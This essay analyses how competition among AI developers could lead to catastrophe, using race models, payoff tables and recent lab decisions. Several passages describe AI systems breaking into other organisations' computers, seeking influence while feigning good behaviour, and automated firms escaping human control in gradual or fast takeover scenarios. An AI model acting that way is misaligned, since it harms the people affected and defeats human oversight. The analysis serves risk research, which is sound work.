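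A racing company may also lose little enough from a short delay to accept it. In Gan's baseline, a lab that finishes a month later loses about 2.75 percent of its expected payoff, so a six-week delay would lose it about 4 percent. A lab that believed racing carried a 75 percent risk of catastrophe would gain from the delay if it lowered that risk to about 74 percent. If the lab believed the risk was only 10 percent, the delay would have to lower it to about 6 percent. The comparison is rough because the labs in Gan's model don't choose whether to pause, but it suggests that it would not be surprising for a company whose leaders take the danger seriously to accept a six-week delay.

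Some of the work would also appeal to a company that only wanted to win. UA.News reports that Anthropic has moved sensitive training to isolated computing clusters, which makes its models harder to steal. This prevents misuse and protects Anthropic's lead. Wanting to win doesn't explain as easily why dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to teams that work on safety, security and monitoring, or why more than 100 other employees were in the process of moving.

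OpenAI's decision also has a commercial explanation. During 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into other organisations' computer systems. A model that does this exposes its developer to lawsuits and puts customers off. OpenAI might have held back such a product even if it didn't fear a wider catastrophe. If so, the safety-performance trade-off didn't apply here, because the unsafe model was also a worse product.

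The companies may also have hoped for restraint in return. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call in September for a slower pace, according to the Indian Express, although Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. A few hours after Amodei's November essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass humans. This looks a little like the conditional pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm holds back because it expects the other to. But making a proposal requires no sacrifice, and Amodei doesn't think voluntary measures are enough. He wants Congress to require testing, outside evaluators and limits on pace, so that a company that slows down doesn't just lose its place to a competitor.

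Competition still seems to have limited how much Anthropic would slow down. It now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, which slows this feedback loop. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from rivals and investors. Anthropic had sold shares to the public less than two weeks before the announcement. Amodei still rejects a complete stop, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

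January will be a better test. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. If it did so while a rival was overtaking it, it would lose much more than 4 percent, and its decision would be hard to explain with a model in which companies care mainly about coming first.

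## Does catastrophe from competition depend on how fast AI takes off?

In the race models, competition causes a catastrophe when a hurried developer builds an AI that goes wrong. Some researchers describe a slower process, in which many companies and governments each hand more control to AI to avoid falling behind. One might conclude that coordination failure is dangerous only when AI develops gradually among many actors, and that a sudden takeover by a single AI would be a purely technical failure.

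### Losing control gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without any AI seizing power. Economies and governments now need people. About 60 percent of American GDP goes to labour, and workers' spending influences what companies produce. A government funded by workers' taxes also has a reason to listen to them. If AI did nearly all the work and governments taxed AI profits instead, that reason would weaken, and strikes would lose most of their force.

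Competition drives this process because a company that keeps people in charge of decisions is slower than one that doesn't. Suppose two companies start the same size, and the one that keeps people in charge grows ten percentage points a year more slowly. It will be half the size of its rival after about seven years, or after about 70 years if the difference is only one point. All the companies might prefer a world in which people stayed in charge, but none could bring it about alone. Kulveit and colleagues think that making each AI do what its designers intended would not be enough to prevent this.

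The AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a story of this kind in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Companies buy software that can do a manager's job, and those that don't automate fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, at a speed regulators can't follow. They also sell people cheap goods, so nobody can show a court that they are doing harm. By the time people realise the companies no longer serve them, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

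Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and then with banks that automate instead of being left behind, but the ending is always the same. He compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant, who will get there whoever is in front. Making one company behave better would therefore change little, because another would take over its role.

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) also describes a catastrophe that begins gradually. Christiano expects AI to be better at achieving goals that people can measure than goals they care about. A police force might use it to reduce the number of reported crimes, for example by discouraging complaints. Some AI systems might also seek influence, and behave well as long as that helped them get it. A war or a serious cyberattack could then set off a chain of failures from which people couldn't recover,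 so years of gradual change could end in a sudden catastrophe.

Coordination failure plays a smaller part in Christiano's account than in the other two. He describes what could happen if researchers fail at the technical task of making AI do what its operators intend. Competition makes the problem harder to stop, because a state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily, but it isn't the original cause. A catastrophe can therefore be gradual without being mainly a coordination failure.

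*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that accounts like Kulveit and colleagues' describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička argues that people have often resisted new technologies or changed their direction. He expects AI to provoke political movements and possibly major social conflict, which could slow or reverse the process.

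The gradual accounts include some resistance but predict that competition will defeat it. Kulveit and colleagues think companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. In one version of Critch's story, countries with strict rules either loosen them or lose importance. Jedlička's objection seems strongest for the early stages, when a strike can still stop production and voters can still choose a government that can regulate. If people wait until AI does most of the work, they will have much less bargaining power.

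### One hurried system and one winner

The race models describe another way for competition to end in catastrophe, which doesn't need a long decline:

1. Several developers compete to build a very powerful AI, and each expects the first to get most of the reward.
2. A developer that takes fewer precautions is more likely to come first.
3. The developers therefore take fewer precautions than they would all prefer.
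4. The winner's AI can cause a shared disaster by itself.
5. If the developers had agreed to take full precautions and kept to the agreement, the disaster would probably not have happened.

If these premises are true, a failure to coordinate can lead to a catastrophe caused by a single AI, with a single winner. Several developers have to be competing before anyone builds the AI, but only one needs to hold power afterwards. A unipolar outcome is therefore not evidence against competition as a cause.

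Critch doesn't tie coordination failure to slow change either. He writes that the processes he describes can arise at any speed, and he counts the 2013 model's race to the bottom on safety among them. In one of his fast stories, a company releases software that lets automated organisations bargain on their own. Within three months, many of these organisations can reliably predict and influence human institutions. Early in the second year, they are covering the Earth with factories that build more factories.

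Critch's stories, whether takeoff is fast or slow, all end with several powers, and he deliberately leaves out stories that end with one. Christiano's view is closer to the race models. He thinks that if takeoff is fast enough, the basic problems stay the same but happen inside one AI laboratory instead of across the world. That laboratory might still have rivals, and fear of them could lead it to skip the checks that would have revealed the problem.

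The second and fifth premises are the easiest to doubt. Developers have no reason to drop precautions that don't slow them down. And if nobody knows how to make a powerful AI safe, agreeing to take every known precaution might not prevent the disaster.

### What speed changes in the race model

The 2013 model does not include takeoff speed, so its formulas are the same whether the winner's AI takes a week or twenty years to surpass people. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first AI will be very powerful and transformative.

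A fast takeoff is one reason to believe that assumption. If the winner's AI improves too quickly for anyone to catch up, the runner-up may get nothing, which means higher enmity in the model. But a fast takeoff may also widen the gap between the leader and the runner-up, and a wider gap lets the leader be more careful. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety is the capability gap divided by enmity, *s* = Δ/*e*, so the two effects oppose each other.

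Suppose that in a slow takeoff the gap is 0.2 and enmity is 0.4. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the disaster risk is 50 percent. A fast takeoff could change this in several ways:

| Effect of a fast takeoff | Gap (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles enmity only | 0.2 | 0.8 | 75% |
| Doubles both | 0.4 | 0.8 | 50% |
| Triples the gap and doubles enmity | 0.6 | 0.8 | 25% |

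If the gap and enmity both double, the leader's safety doesn't change. Enmity can't exceed 1 in this model, so once it reaches 1 and the winner takes everything, greater speed can affect the formula only through the gap.

The larger prize probably affects developers before the wider gap does, though. Developers who expect a fast takeoff next year have a reason to hurry now, while they are still close together. The gap widens only after the leader's takeoff has begun, and by then the leader may have cut many of its precautions. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the gap doesn't affect their choices, and a larger prize can only make them less careful.

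After the takeoff begins, a leader that is three months ahead can still pause for only three months before its rival catches up. But if AI also made safety research faster, the leader could get more of it done in those months than before.

Speed also affects how easily people can correct a mistake. Critch notes that a slow war leaves more chances for someone to make peace, and a slow AI race likewise leaves more time to notice the danger and negotiate. But developers can use that time to cut safety further, in the small steps that Armstrong and colleagues describe.

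### Short races and long races

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, represent time in a race model as rounds of development. Two players compete for a prize *B*, which goes to whoever first completes *W* rounds. They also share an income *b* from their products in every round. When *W* is small, the prize is worth much more per round than the income, so players care mainly about speed. When *W* is very large, the prize adds almost nothing to what a player earns per round.

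In the main example, the prize is 10,000 and ordinary income is 4 per round. Playing safe costs a player 1 per round. An unsafe player moves 1.5 times as fast, but if it is unsafe throughout, it has a 60 percent chance of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. An unsafe player also has a 50 percent chance each round of being found out, in which case it earns no income for that round.

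The formulas give these average payoffs per round:

| Player and rival | Short race (100 rounds) | Long race (1 million rounds) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, against a safe rival | 51 | 1.0 |
| Unsafe, against a safe rival | 60 | 0.5 |
| Safe, against an unsafe rival | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Unsafe, against an unsafe rival | 31 | 0.6 |

Whatever its rival does, a player does better by being unsafe in the short race and safe in the long one. In the short race, both players would earn more if both were safe, but each still has an incentive to be unsafe. The races differ only in the number of rounds, since the prize, the speed advantage and the chance of a setback are the same in both.

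Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 players who tend to copy those who earn more, rather than working out their best choice. In a short race, two safe players earn more than two unsafe ones if the risk of a setback is above 33 percent. But unsafe play still spreads at any risk below 78 percent, because an unsafe player who meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Between 33 and 78 percent, players therefore end up unsafe although they would all be better off safe. When five players race instead of two, this range extends to 94 percent, because a larger group is more likely to include someone unsafe who wins.

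Some players in the simulation are conditionally safe, meaning they start out safe and then copy what their rival did in the previous round. This doesn't make a short race any safer, because an unsafe rival gets ahead in the first round and keeps that lead to the end.

In a long race, unsafe play survives mainly when the risk is low and monitoring is weak. If nobody detects unsafe play, it prevails when the risk of a setback is below 25 percent. This threshold rises to 50 percent if an unsafe player's setback also destroys its rival's earnings, because playing safe then protects a player less, as in other models with a shared disaster.

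Han and colleagues also find that players in a long race can be too cautious. With the 50 percent chance of discovery, safe play prevails even when there is no risk of a setback, although two unsafe players would then earn 1.5 per round and two safe ones only 1. They suggest that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking in such races. But they measure social welfare by the players' average earnings. An AI disaster would harm many people outside the race, so a risk worth taking for the developers could still be bad for everyone else.

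The 33 percent figure also depends on counting payoffs per round. Two unsafe players finish in two-thirds of the time, so the same prize counts for 1.5 times as much. This makes sense if companies can go straight on to another race, but less sense if the prize exists only once. If players cared about their total payoff instead, then (leaving ordinary income aside) both would be better off playing safe at any level of risk, but unsafe play would prevail at risks up to 67 percent.

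Another limitation is that players learn by copying others who have already raced, which is possible across many small races but not after a race that ends in global catastrophe.

In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulated the same race on different networks of competitors. In both short and long races, unsafe play became less common when a few players had many rivals and most had only a few, but it hardly changed when every player had four rivals. A handful of leading AI companies that all compete with one another looks more like the network with equal numbers of rivals, so the drop in unsafe play may not apply to them.

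The length of a race is separate from whether AI capability jumps suddenly. Companies could race for six months to win a government contract without any jump at the end. Developers could also work for decades before one of them built an AI that surpassed people within a week, which in Han and colleagues' terms would be a long race with a fast takeoff.

The prize per round matters more than the number of rounds. If the million-round race had a prize of 100 million instead of 10,000, the prize would again be worth 100 per round, and players would have the same reason to be unsafe as in the short race. A fast takeoff could make even a long race dangerous by making the prize enormous. A long race could also become more dangerous near its end. Players in the model follow one strategy throughout, but real developers who saw that the prize was only 100 rounds away could start behaving as they would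 in a short race.

### Racing or technical difficulty?

A sceptic could accept that developers race but still blame the disaster on the difficulty of making AI safe, arguing that the race would have done no harm if the winner had known how to control its AI.

The 2013 model can help test this objection. Suppose full precautions work only with probability *q*, so an AI with safety level *s* avoids disaster with probability *qs*. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, *q* is 1. If two teams have no information about capability, and μ and *e* both equal 1, they still choose a safety level of 0.5 when *q* is lower, because lowering *q* reduces the gain from cutting safety and the resulting loss in the same proportion. The disaster risk is 1 − 0.5*q* if they race, and 1 − *q* if they cooperate and take full precautions.

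| Chance that full precautions work (*q*) | Risk if the teams race | Risk if they cooperate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 50 points |
| 0.9 | 55% | 10% | 45 points |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50% | 25 points |
| 0.2 | 90% | 80% | 10 points |

These numbers are illustrative and do not estimate the real risk. The sceptic could be mostly right or mostly wrong, depending on *q*. Racing accounts for most of the danger if precautions are 90 percent likely to work, but if they are only 20 percent likely to work, the teams would probably cause a disaster even if they cooperated perfectly.

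The objection is too strong in one respect, though. Even if *q* were 1, so that the teams knew exactly how to make AI safe, racing would still carry a 50 percent risk, because the teams wouldn't be willing to apply everything they knew.

There is no single correct way to divide the blame between competition and the unsolved technical problem. When *q* is 0.2, cooperation alone lowers the risk from 90 to 80 percent, and solving the technical problem alone lowers it to 50 percent. Doing both lowers it to zero, a reduction of 90 percentage points, although the separate reductions add up to only 50. Each makes the other more useful, so the reduction credited to each depends on which is counted first.

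The table may also understate what cooperation could achieve, because it assumes that the teams build the AI immediately even if full precautions will probably fail. Teams that trusted one another could wait instead. If more time for safety research raised *q* from 0.2 to 0.9, the risk for teams that waited and then took full precautions would fall from 80 to 10 percent. In that case, much of the risk that seems due to technical difficulty would be due to racing, because waiting would have given the teams time to solve the problem. If the problem can't be solved at all, waiting helps only until somebody builds the AI.

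Critch makes a similar point about accidents with a story he calls a flash war. Two countries each set up an automatic system to retaliate against any attack. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. Better engineering could have prevented the war, and so could an agreement not to threaten automatic retaliation. Critch concludes that a disaster can be both an accident and the result of how the countries dealt with each other.

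The same question arises for the gradual accounts. In Critch's story of the automated companies, the companies' true objectives are hidden in huge numbers of parameters that nobody understands. The owners of a company presumably wouldn't let it use up the air they breathe unless they had lost control of it, which sounds like a technical failure. But they might have given up some of that control deliberately. Reviewing every decision its AI makes slows a company down, so a board might stop doing it to keep up with competitors. This is the same safety-performance trade-off, made by many companies over many years.

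### Whether a fast takeoff is necessary

Competition can cause a catastrophe without a fast takeoff. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms have no final prize to win, but they still race if they think the danger is low enough. Unsafe play can also survive in Han and colleagues' model of a long race, where the prize adds almost nothing to a player's income. In both models, steady profits are enough to make developers take risks they share with their rivals. Kulveit and colleagues describe much the same incentive, but in their account people lose influence slowly instead of in one disaster.

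A fast takeoff is not sufficient either. If only one developer could build the AI, a fast takeoff could still go wrong, but competition wouldn't be the reason. Even when rivals compete for a winner-take-all prize, racing need not add any danger. In the 2013 model, two uninformed teams with μ = 2 and *e* = 1 choose full safety, and a leader that knows it is far enough ahead can do the same and still win, however fast the takeoff.

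On balance, a fast takeoff probably makes competition more dangerous, mainly because developers would start to hurry before any of them had a comfortable lead. It can also make the prize larger and leave less time to notice and repair a mistake. A fast takeoff can give the leader more room to be careful, but the leader may not use it.

Competitors could also hurry towards a fast takeoff that never comes, since belief in the prize is enough to start a race. Jedlička uses the example of a bank that fails because its customers believe it will and all withdraw their money. He thinks expecting a sudden leap in AI could likewise cause serious conflict before the leap happens, an upheaval he calls a "social singularity".
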